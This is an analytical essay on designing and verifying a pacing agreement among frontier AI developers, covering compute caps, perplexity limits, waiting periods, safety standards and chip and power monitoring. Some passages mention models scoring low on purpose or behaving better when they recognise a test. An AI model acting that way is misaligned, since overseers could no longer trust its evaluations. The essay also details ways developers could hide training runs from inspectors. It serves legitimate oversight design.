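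Companies did best on promises to publish something, which took little effort to keep and were easy for anyone to check. A deadline helped outsiders judge whether a company had complied, but eight of the twenty Seoul signatories missed theirs, and Mistral and Z.ai still hadn't delivered by June 2026. Making a promise easy to check isn't enough to ensure that companies keep it if they face no consequences for breaking it.

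Companies were worst at keeping promises that would have put them at a disadvantage if their rivals carried on. The four leading developers that had pledged to pause all weakened or dropped the pledge, and several cited their competitors as a reason. This pattern fits the prisoner's dilemma, and it is some evidence that a promise would last longer if it applied only when other companies did the same. The evidence is indirect because no group of companies has tried such a promise.

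The sample is too small to support more than that, with only about a dozen promises, mostly from the same few companies. The promises with clear deadlines were also mostly public and easy to keep, so it is impossible to tell which of these features mattered. Frontier Model Forum members may have scored well because they are more conscientious, or because they have more staff to write reports. Disputed promises also attract more attention than those that companies quietly keep, so the table probably makes the record look worse than it is. None of the promises gave a competitor the right to claim damages or any other remedy for a breach, so the record can't show how companies would behave if one did.

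## Choosing what the agreement limits

People could read the wording of OpenAI's September pause in two ways. A contract between rivals needs a clearer limit, ideally one that two people would get the same answer for if they measured it separately. Developers and researchers have suggested seven limits: the computing power in a training run, a score on a capability test, the yearly rise of an index of such scores, perplexity, the share of AI research that AI does, a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one, and a safety standard that a company must meet before continuing.

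All seven are proxies for what people care about, which is whether models are becoming dangerous faster than anyone can make them safe. A company could therefore stay within a limit on any one of them and still do what the agreement is meant to prevent.

### Computing power per training run

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. For the main stage of training, a common approximation is 6 × the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) × the number of tokens (the fragments of words it trains on). A model with 2 trillion parameters that trains on 42 trillion tokens uses about 5e26 FLOP, which is a 5 followed by 26 zeros. The total can also be calculated from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. 100,000 chips that each perform 4e14 operations a second would take about 145 days to reach 5e26 FLOP.

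The company holds the data on its training compute, but outsiders can check them against its chips and electricity use. The company also knows the total before a training run starts, and a FLOP is the same at every company. No other quantity on the list has all of these advantages.

A fixed cap on computing power weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x. The table shows how these rates affect a cap fixed at 5e26 FLOP.

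| Efficiency gain per year | What a 5e26 run is worth after two years | Cap that would cancel out the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 3.2 times as much | 1.5e26 |
| 3x | 9 times as much | 5.6e25 |
| 5.3x | 28 times as much | 1.8e25 |
| 6x | 36 times as much | 1.4e25 |

The 2012–2023 estimate predates most of the help that AI now gives to AI researchers. In a 5 November report quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If scores rise in step with the logarithm of the product of computing power and efficiency, and efficiency used to improve 3x a year, it would now have to be improving by at least 3 to the power of 1.9, or about 8x a year. METR's overall range for the acceleration is 1.3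 to 3 times, which gives about 4x a year at the low end and 27x at the high end. This inference is rough because scores may not follow computing power so closely. Even so, 6x no longer looks like the pessimistic case.

A cap still slows companies down a lot. If they would otherwise have quadrupled their computing power each year while efficiency tripled, the effective computing power of their runs would grow 144-fold in two years, compared with 9-fold under the cap. But AI increasingly produces the efficiency gains that erode the cap, so it would erode fastest during rapid recursive self-improvement, when people would most want it to hold.

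Drafters could lower the cap each year to compensate, but they would need to know how fast efficiency is improving, and only the companies have good data on that. If the cap falls threefold a year and efficiency improves sixfold, then after two years the largest permitted training run is effectively four times as large as intended.

A company could also get around the definition of a run by pretraining a model just within the cap and then using as much computing power again for reinforcement learning, or by splitting one run into several. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total. An agreement should do the same and also count the computing power that other models use to generate training data. Even then, a cap on training wouldn't limit how many copies of a finished model a company runs to do research.

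### Capability scores and indices

A capability threshold on a named test, like the trigger in *Coordinated pausing*, is closer to the danger itself. Whoever runs the test holds the results. These are available only after training or, at the earliest, when the company tests a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training. Scores are comparable between companies if everyone uses the same tasks, tools and budget for each attempt.

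Tests become less useful as models improve, though. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki pointed out that by the time of GPT-4, models had largely saturated the benchmarks from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era. He also expects the next models to have important new capabilities that he can't name and that "we may not be testing for". A threshold on a named test can't cover capabilities that the test doesn't measure.

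Companies normally want high test scores, but a limit on scores would also give them a reason to score low on the day of the test. A company might pass and then improve the model the following week, so an agreement would have to require tests at intervals, including after release.

An index avoids dependence on any one test. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index by fitting a statistical model in which an AI model's score depends on the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty. The index can therefore place two AI models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so a percentage increase would be meaningless, and an agreement would have to limit the rise in points per year.

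How strictly an agreement limits the pace of AI progress depends on the measure of capability it uses. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Companies negotiating a limit would have an incentive to choose the fourth, since faster progress might be less apparent on it.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how imprecise the result would be. Using Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If an agreement had limited each company to twice its earlier rate, the best estimate would be just under the limit and the top of the interval far above it. A competitor therefore could not have proved a breach, even with eleven weeks of access to internal data.

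The result also depends on which models count. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. An index limit that covered only public releases would miss the models a company uses in its own research. METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make it a poor baseline.

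A limit on each company's yearly rise would be unfair to the followers too. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an apparent jump by Anthropic may partly reflect the company catching up with its rivals, or the one-off effect of an unusually large training run. A follower that closed the gap would break the limit while a leader far ahead kept to it. One fix is a common ceiling that rises by a set number of points a year. If the ceiling starts at the leader's score of 160 and rises by 10, a follower at 150 may gain 20 points in the first year. Followers would be more willing to sign this agreement, but it wouldn't slow them until they reached the ceiling.

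### Perplexity

Pachocki proposed a different measure, and OpenAI repeated the proposal in its essay of 30 November. Language models work by assigning a probability to every possible next token in a text. Perplexity summarises how much probability a model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N] )

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token given all the earlier ones. The expression inside the outer brackets is the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model assigned them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The log-perplexity is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.83, equivalent to choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

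OpenAI measures this on held-out data, which is text it doesn't use for training. The perplexities below are calculated assuming that it uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Capability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
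| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He didn't say where the first limit should be, though the 0.68 to 0.70 window is the obvious candidate.

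A company can calculate the measure during training, before the model is finished. Unlike a cap on computing power, the measure also reflects gains in efficiency, whether people or AI systems found them. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, thought it much better than computing power alone for this reason.

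OpenAI concedes four weaknesses:

- Developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do and doesn't lower its perplexity at all.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because some of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger jumps in intelligence.

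The third weakness is the most damaging. Zvi points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 could have let through GPT-5.2 and the whole shift to reasoning models. Zvi concludes that perplexity misses "at least half the picture".

The unknown floor makes it hard to choose a numerical limit. A step from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 15% of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.30, but 44% if the floor is 0.60. If drafters set a series of evenly spaced limits, the last one could allow a far bigger advance than the first.

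Comparing models from different companies is easier. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and Mint's *Explained* notes that perplexities are comparable only with the same text and the same tokenization. Suppose two models give the same overall probability to a 1,000-byte passage, with a total loss of 300. If one company's tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 1.2. If the other company's tokenizer cuts it into 300 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 1.0, and that model looks better. Dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens, and converting it to bits, gives both models 0.43 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested this unit for comparisons between labs.

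A common test text is harder to arrange. OpenAI measured its published scores on its internal codebase, which it can't reasonably share with every rival. Microsoft could report a comparable score for its MAI-2 Base model only because it had access to OpenAI's test set and uses the same tokenizer. Suleyman called this a special case. The score was 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi urged Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too, but thought securities rules might make this difficult for Anthropic until 14 December, after its IPO.

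A company that wanted to evade a perplexity limit would need to make its model look worse than it is. It could stop pretraining just short of the threshold and put its remaining resources into reinforcement learning. It could also leave out training data that resembles the test text. If the test text is computer code, a model trained on less code would score badly but might still be excellent at biology. A neutral body could hold several secret test texts on different subjects, which would address the omission of training data but not the shift to reinforcement learning.

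### The share of AI research done by AI

There is no agreed way to measure how much of a company's research is done by AI, and existing measures produce very different results for the same company in the same year. This makes it difficult to limit AI's share of the research, though such a limit seems a natural response to the fear of recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But he calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output if the new code is as good as the old, though he says some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, while METR estimated about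 2 times for the company as a whole. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

These figures can all be roughly right. If AI makes half of a research project 12 times faster and the other half is waiting for experiments to finish, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. But a limit such as "no more than three times faster with AI" would be either broken long ago or comfortably met, depending on which figure the agreement used.

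A limit on only autonomous research would be easier to define, but it would miss most of AI's contribution so far. Staff told METR that AI still speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, not by working fully autonomously. A company could also keep the autonomous share close to zero by having an employee approve each step, even with little thought.

The company also controls all the data. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Zvi quotes METR's statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This concern is fair, and it applies with more force to a pacing agreement,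 where competitors would be asking for the data.

Companies' own summaries are a poor replacement. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration of the company's AI development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already includes a threshold for this, worded as "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably crossed it, but the wording is so vague that a company can always dispute the claim.

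The share of research done by AI is therefore worth reporting to outside evaluators as a warning sign, but it isn't suitable as the limit in a contract.

### Waiting periods

Counting the days in a waiting period requires only a calendar, and a day is the same length at every company. Anthropic may lengthen its 14-day trial over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Mynavi News reports that Amodei's proposed law would let the responsible agency extend the waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

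The effect of the wait depends on how often new models arrive. If a company finishes one every 120 days, a 14-day wait removes about 12% of the time in which the model could help build its successor, and a 60-day wait removes half. The interval may already be shorter than 120 days. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October. The table also shows a 45-day interval for comparison.

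| Waiting period | Time removed, one model every 120 days | Time removed, one model every 45 days | Most generations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 31% | 26 |
| 60 days | 50% | 100% | 6 |
| 90 days | 75% | 100% | 4 |

The last column shows how a waiting period limits the speed of self-improvement. If each model has to wait 60 days before it can contribute to the next, there can be at most six generations of self-improvement in a year, even if training took no time. A 14-day wait would allow 26, far more than any company now produces, so it would do little to slow the present pace. Amodei reasonably argues that even 14 days would prevent the tightest version of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one, and would give people more time to study the new model first.

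Even a longer wait slows research much less than one might expect from the percentages, because the company can keep using its previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as unaided work and the new one makes it 2.2 times as fast (both figures are invented). Over a 120-day cycle, a 14-day wait then reduces the company's progress by about 2%, a 60-day wait by 9%, and a 90-day wait by 14%. The reduction is larger if each model is a much better researcher than the last, which is the scenario a waiting period is meant for. Slowing companies down substantially today would require other measures as well.

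*Today's AI safety posts*, by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), quotes the wording of Anthropic's trial in full. Two phrases in it would cause trouble in a contract. The 14 days start "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", and the promise rules out "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".

The first phrase leaves unclear whose frontier is meant. If it is the industry's, a company in second place never has to wait. It should be the company's own, so that the rule covers any model that beats the company's previous best on any of a fixed list of tests. The version Amodei proposes for law covers only models with much greater capabilities, so a company could avoid it by training a series of models that are each slightly better than the last. An agreement could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a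 full waiting period.

"Model" and "after training" need definitions too. A company that uses a checkpoint from an unfinished run for research hasn't used a model "after training". The rule should therefore apply as soon as any checkpoint passes the tests, but the waiting period should start only when the company registers the finished version with an outside body. Smaller models trained on the new model's output should have to wait as well. Otherwise the company could copy most of the new model's ability into one that falls below the rule's threshold.

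The phrase "aimed at" is worse because it depends on the researchers' intentions, which an outsider can't inspect. With access, an outsider can inspect where a model's work ends up. The agreement should therefore define capability research as any model use whose output goes into the training of a later model: code for the training system, training data, scores that a reinforcement learning run uses as rewards, or the design of an experiment on better training methods. Evaluators could check compliance using access logs and records of who changed which code.

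This definition also limits the damage from Anthropic's exemption for safety and security work, much of which improves capabilities too. Under an output rule, staff could use the new model for a registered safety project from the first day, but nothing it produced could enter the next model's training until the period ended. The rule would sometimes delay a useful safety fix, so it would need an exception for urgent repairs that the evaluators approve.

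The agreement would also have to limit how signatories use each other's models. Anthropic's promise covers only its own conduct, so if it released a model to customers on the third day, the promise would not stop a rival from using that model to improve the rival's own models.

### Safety standards

The limits described so far slow a company down whether or not its models are safe. Under a safety standard, a company continues at full speed as long as it can show that it has adequate safeguards, and stops when it can't. Amodei and OpenAI both proposed standards of this kind in November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes to focus on monitorability for the first of its capability thresholds, because more capable models have been harder to monitor. Monitorability is roughly how well people can tell what a model is doing and why.

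This comes closest to the purpose of a pacing agreement, and it is the hardest to put into numbers. If outsiders plant 200 attempts at sabotage in a model's work and the company's monitor catches every one, they can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than about 1.5% of such attempts. Catching all 200 is a usable pass mark, and any signatory could take the same test. But the test covers only the kinds of sabotage that the outsiders thought of, and a model that recognises it might behave better during it. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them.

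Most of a safety case can't be reduced to a pass mark. It is an argument written by the company, and most of the supporting evidence is private. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument from February that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion, and noted that the argument relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. Under a pacing agreement, someone would need the power to reject a safety case like this one and delay the next training run until the company improved its argument.

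Without that power, a company can follow the wording of a commitment without fulfilling its purpose. Zvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. OpenAI accepts that interpreting any such standard will require "some degree of judgment". The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed the problem with leaving that judgment to the company that wants to release the model.

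The standard could also be so strict that no company can meet it. It would then become a ban, and the signatories would be under heavy pressure to weaken it. Judging by how the leading developers treated their earlier pledges to pause, that pressure will probably succeed unless someone outside the companies must consent to any change.

### Comparing the limits and combining two

| Limit | Purpose | Ease of checking | Main loophole |
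|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per run | Slow the growth of training runs | Fairly easy; known in advance | Efficiency gains make each run worth more |
| Capability score | Trigger duties at a dangerous ability | Moderate; needs a finished model or checkpoint | Low scores on the day; abilities nobody tests |
| Yearly rise of an index | Limit overall speed | Hard; wide margin of error | Leaving out unreleased models; choice of baseline |
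| Perplexity | Limit the underlying model, however the company built it | Moderate with a common text and unit; hard without | Progress after pretraining |
| AI's share of research | Limit recursive self-improvement | Very hard; companies hold all the data | Employees who approve AI's work as a formality |
| Waiting period | Limit how often models improve their successors | Easy for the dates; hard for internal use | Calling capability research safety work |
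| Safety standard | Make progress depend on safeguards | Hard; requires judgment | A safety case that is adequate only on paper |

No single limit is good enough, so it makes sense to combine two that fail for different reasons. The strongest pair is probably a computing cap and a safety standard. The cap fails when a company finds a way to build a dangerous model with less computing, but the standard would still apply to that model if it covered every model better than the company's previous best, however little computing was used to train it. The standard fails when the assessors are too lenient or the company misleads them. The cap would still limit the size of the next training run, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. To get past both, a company would need a large gain in efficiency and a safety case that wrongly passed.

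The two could be linked, so that a signatory may exceed 5e26 FLOP only after its best existing model has met the standard. OpenAI's proposal has a similar structure but uses perplexity instead of computing power. Perplexity would be the better trigger for catching efficiency gains, but the companies don't yet have a common test text. They can all count FLOP, so drafters could start with that and switch to perplexity once a common text exists.

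A cap of this kind would have to fall over time, and the companies shouldn't decide by how much. An outside body with access to their efficiency data could reset it every six months or so. Adding a 60-day waiting period would be useful even though it would slow a company relatively little, because whoever assesses a new model against the standard will need about that long.

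## Checking training runs and computing power

A computing cap restrains a company only if someone else can tell when the company exceeds it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split verification into two checks. Inspectors have to check that the work a company declares really happened and followed the rules, and that the company declared all its work. The second check is harder because no document can prove that a training run didn't take place. At most, inspectors can account for so many of a company's chips that too few remain for a forbidden run.

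A company that wants to cheat will target the check that is easiest to evade, so a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Perfect records from every declared data centre do little to prevent cheating if the company can secretly rent another one.

### Counting the chips

Checking starts with each company listing the serial number and location of every AI chip it controls. In an early and detailed proposal for monitoring training, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) has inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, to confirm that the company hasn't secretly resold them. Cameras and guarded exits can then show whether chips leave the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that a chip registry and physical counts would each take less than a year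 to set up.

A company could leave chips off the list it gives inspectors, so they need a second source. Few firms make advanced AI chips, so it is practical to compare the list with those firms' sales records. Financial auditors similarly ask a bank directly for a client's balance. A pacing agreement could require each signatory to authorise its chip suppliers, cloud providers and electricity companies to answer the inspectors' questions. The agreement should also cover rented chips and those of subsidiaries.

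For a small company, the chip inventory alone may be enough to show that it stayed under a compute cap. As calculated earlier, 100,000 chips would need about 145 days to reach 5e26 FLOP, so a company with that many couldn't exceed a 5e26 FLOP cap in 100 days.

### Declaring a run and keeping records of it

Before a large training run starts, the company would declare how much computing power the run will use, on which chips and dates, and with what code, data and settings. The threshold for declaring a run should be well below the cap, so that inspectors already know about any run that might grow past the cap.

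Much of this is secret, so the company could hand over a cryptographic commitment instead. This is a short string, called a hash, that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. When the company later shows an inspector the file, the inspector can recompute the hash to check whether it is the same file. The company should add random characters to the file before hashing it, or a rival could discover a short entry, such as a start date, by trying every possible date.

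If Anthropic had deposited a cryptographic commitment to its training schedule in the summer, it could now prove that the schedule listed November at that time. But this would show only that the file hadn't changed since then, and the schedule could have been false from the start.

Shavit proposes taking evidence from the chips themselves. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) would copy whatever part of the model's weights was in the chip's memory and store a hash of it for inspectors. If the timing were predictable, the company could swap in false weights just beforehand. The company would also keep a training transcript of the training data, settings and checkpoints. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, the company would have to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. Shavit thought that a convincing false transcript would probably be very hard to make,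 but left the tests for detecting one as an open problem.

Keeping transcripts requires no new science, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that a registry of them would take less than a year to build. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically signs and hashes training records so that anyone can detect later tampering. So far it handles only small tasks with tables and images. The firmware is a bigger obstacle, because many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips sold by 2023 lack the security features that Shavit's scheme needs.

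### Re-running part of the work

Repeating a whole frontier training run to check it would take as much computing power as the original. Inspectors can instead pick two checkpoints, train from the earlier one on the declared data, and see whether the result matches the later one.

Suppose a company divides a run of 1e26 FLOP into 1,000 stretches and falsifies 50 of them. If inspectors re-run 45 stretches at random, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one false one. This takes 4.5% of the original computing power, or about 1,300 chips for 100 days. Dividing the run into 10,000 shorter stretches would reduce the computing power needed to a tenth of that, provided the company still falsified 5% of them.

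Two runs of the same code rarely match exactly, because tiny rounding differences between chips accumulate. Inspectors therefore have to accept some mismatch, and a company may be able to design code and data that exploit this allowance. Baker and colleagues list detecting such code and data among the unsolved problems.

Even a perfect match doesn't show what else the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart give the example of recomputation, in which chips repeat some calculations during training because storing the results would take too much memory. Full recomputation raises the work from about 6 operations per parameter and token to about 8. A company could declare full recomputation on a 5e26-operation run, skip it, and have about 1.7e26 operations to spare. Re-running the declared work wouldn't reveal this, because recomputation doesn't change the finished weights. Inspectors would also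 need to know how long the work should have taken.

### Hiding a run in a large fleet

A chip that performs 4e14 useful operations per second performs about 3.5e19 in a day. A hidden run of 1e26 FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. It would take fewer than 10,000 chips over the same period if they were three times as fast.

How conspicuous that is depends on the size of the company's fleet. The fleets below are hypothetical. The last column shows how many randomly chosen chips inspectors would have to examine after the run for a 90% chance of finding one that took part, assuming Shavit's firmware works on all of them.

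| Chips in the fleet | Share used by the hidden run | Chips to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29% | 7 |
| 500,000 | 5.8% | 39 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9% | 79 |

A company would find it hard to explain away a training run that uses 29% of its fleet, but it could pass off one that uses 2.9% as ordinary work, such as serving customers, testing models or repairing faulty machines. If inspectors could account for 95% of the chip time in the largest fleet, the remaining 5% would be enough for a run of 1.7e26 FLOP in 100 days. To rule out a run of 1e26 FLOP in that time, they would have to account for more than 97%. If the company spread the 1e26 run over a year, it would need only about 7,900 chips at a time, and inspectors would have to account for more than 99%.

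Sampling works much better. Inspectors would need to examine only 79 chips out of a million. Shavit calculated that spreading the run over a longer period would improve the company's chances of escaping detection by less than 5%, because inspectors would have more opportunities to sample each chip. He also estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch any run of 1e25 FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

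These numbers depend on trustworthy records on every chip, which nobody has yet. Even with such records, a snapshot from early in a forbidden run looks just like one from a smaller, permitted run, so Shavit's method guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the threshold. To be sure of catching a run of 1e26 FLOP, inspectors would therefore need to set the threshold at 5e25.

### Recognising training from its power use

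Inspectors could also measure electricity use, which doesn't require them to trust the company's software. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all compute at the same time and then exchange results, repeating this cycle roughly once a second. Their power use rises and falls with the cycle, whereas power use fluctuates irregularly when chips serve customers.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they tested it on simulated data. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight disguises they tried, only one worked well, which was to vary the amount of work in each training step widely. Its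 strongest form hid the run in 73% of five-minute recordings, but the detector still detected 87% of such runs within a day.

This disguise also increased the computing power needed to reach the same result by 93% in a small training experiment. If that holds at larger scale, which nobody has tested, a company would need about 56,000 chips instead of 29,000 to hide the run.

The result is less reassuring for a large fleet, because the hidden run in the simulation used nine-tenths of the power that went to AI work. The simulated data centre also ran several small, permitted training jobs, and a hidden run that used only 3% of a site's power might well look like one of those. A company could also install batteries to smooth out its power use, though inspectors could then put a meter between the batteries and the chips.

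Measuring each chip separately gives a clearer signal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia chip and recorded the current while the chip idled and ran a small model. A monitor then flagged anything that differed from these recordings. It caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate a million chips would produce about 2.7 million false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to monitor a sample of chips, or respond only when many chips trigger alarms at the same time.

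The monitor's reliability also depends on its first recordings. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to read the code running on a chip while they make those recordings.

### Looking for undeclared computing power

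These checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. A company could hide a training run by doing it in a secret building or by renting chips under another name.

If each chip draws 1.1 kilowatts including overhead, as Kimpson and colleagues assumed, 29,000 chips draw about 32 megawatts. An electricity company would notice a new customer of that size, and satellites might pick up the construction or the heat. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power use alone can't be used to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Scher and Thiergart thought that searching for secret sites might work for those with more than 50,000 chips, but the hidden run would fit in a smaller one. They considered tracking chips from the factory more reliable, since chips come from few sources and are hard to find once lost. They expected a system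 for documenting custody along the whole supply chain to take one to three years to set up.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds imports and financial transactions to what investigators can monitor from outside, and warns that deliberate concealment can defeat all such methods. A company can buy chips through an intermediary to hide the purchase, but it still has to pay for them. At a hypothetical price of $30,000 each, 29,000 chips cost $870 million, which would be hard to keep out of audited accounts.

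Renting is easier to disguise because a customer can divide its work among several cloud providers or countries, even if each provider checks who its customers are. Ten accounts with 2,900 chips each would be enough for the hidden run, if the company could train efficiently over the slower connections between them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately plan for the pessimistic case in which companies can do this with little loss of efficiency. An agreement should therefore require cloud providers to report a customer's total use to the inspectors, including use through resellers and related companies.

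### What computing records don't show

Even a complete and honest record of every operation would leave out much of what makes models more capable, including the efficiency gains that weaken a cap on computing power. The experiments that lead to better algorithms can be small. An experiment that uses 1e23 FLOP occupies 100 chips for about a month, far below any plausible threshold for a declaration. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a company could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then use the results in a large run on monitored chips. Inspectors who missed the small cluster could still catch the research by reviewing the large run's code and data for methods the company hasn't accounted for. They would need to be experts, and the company could claim that it had thought of the method recently or read about it elsewhere.

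Reinforcement learning is a more immediate problem, because the model's many attempts at each task involve the same operations as answering customers. If, say, nine-tenths of the computing power goes into these attempts, nine-tenths of the run will look like ordinary use. Kimpson and colleagues tested only training with a regular, synchronised rhythm, so their results don't show whether a power meter could detect the rest of the run.

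Another method that could be ready soon has a similar gap. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips in sets of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models that answer customers in text, but they couldn't exchange data fast enough to pretrain a large model together. Reinforcement learning could partly get around this limit, since the groups would mainly need to send finished attempts and receive updated weights from time to time.

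Inspectors can learn more by tracking where a model's output goes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data that enters or leaves a cluster. These records could expose a company that declared text as answers to customers and then used it in a training job. They would also help enforce a waiting period that covers any output used to train a later model. They would not help with clusters that the company hadn't declared.

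### Checking without exposing secrets

A training transcript contains nearly everything a rival would need to copy a model, so companies have good reason not to hand one over. Every inspector and measuring device is also another possible route for thieves. According to Baker and colleagues, a list of chips and sites is less sensitive because it doesn't contain the code or weights.

Harack and colleagues combine commitments with a neutral data centre, which the parties build and secure together and which none of them controls. It would work as follows:

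1. While a company trains its model, trusted hardware produces hashes of the code, data and weights, and the inspectors keep them.
2. The company later brings the encrypted files into the neutral data centre.
3. The data centre recomputes the hashes to confirm that these are the original files.
4. It re-runs part of the work or tests whether the run complied with the rules.
5. Only the result leaves the building, ideally as a simple pass or fail.

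The trusted hardware could be the chips themselves. Some already offer confidential computing, which lets an agreed program process encrypted data without revealing it to either side. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests confidentially. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break the current versions. The alternative is to put separate devices in the network to record the traffic between chips. These can use older, simpler technology, which makes them easier for both sides to inspect.

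A neutral data centre that held several companies' transcripts would be a very attractive target for spies. The agreement could reduce the risk by having each company bring only the parts of its transcripts that inspectors had selected, and by wiping the machines afterwards. Companies that don't want inspectors in their buildings could send the sampled chips to a neutral inspection site, with the storage removed, as Shavit suggested.

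### Which methods are ready

The estimates below are for schemes that could withstand a determined government, and they assume serious investment. All but those in the last two rows come from Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | Expected development time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, physical counts, cameras | Under 1 year | Access to the sites |
| Registry of training transcripts | Under 1 year | Secrecy |
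| Slow connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Better methods of distributed training |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer a signal | 2–4 years | Protecting the chips' digital keys |
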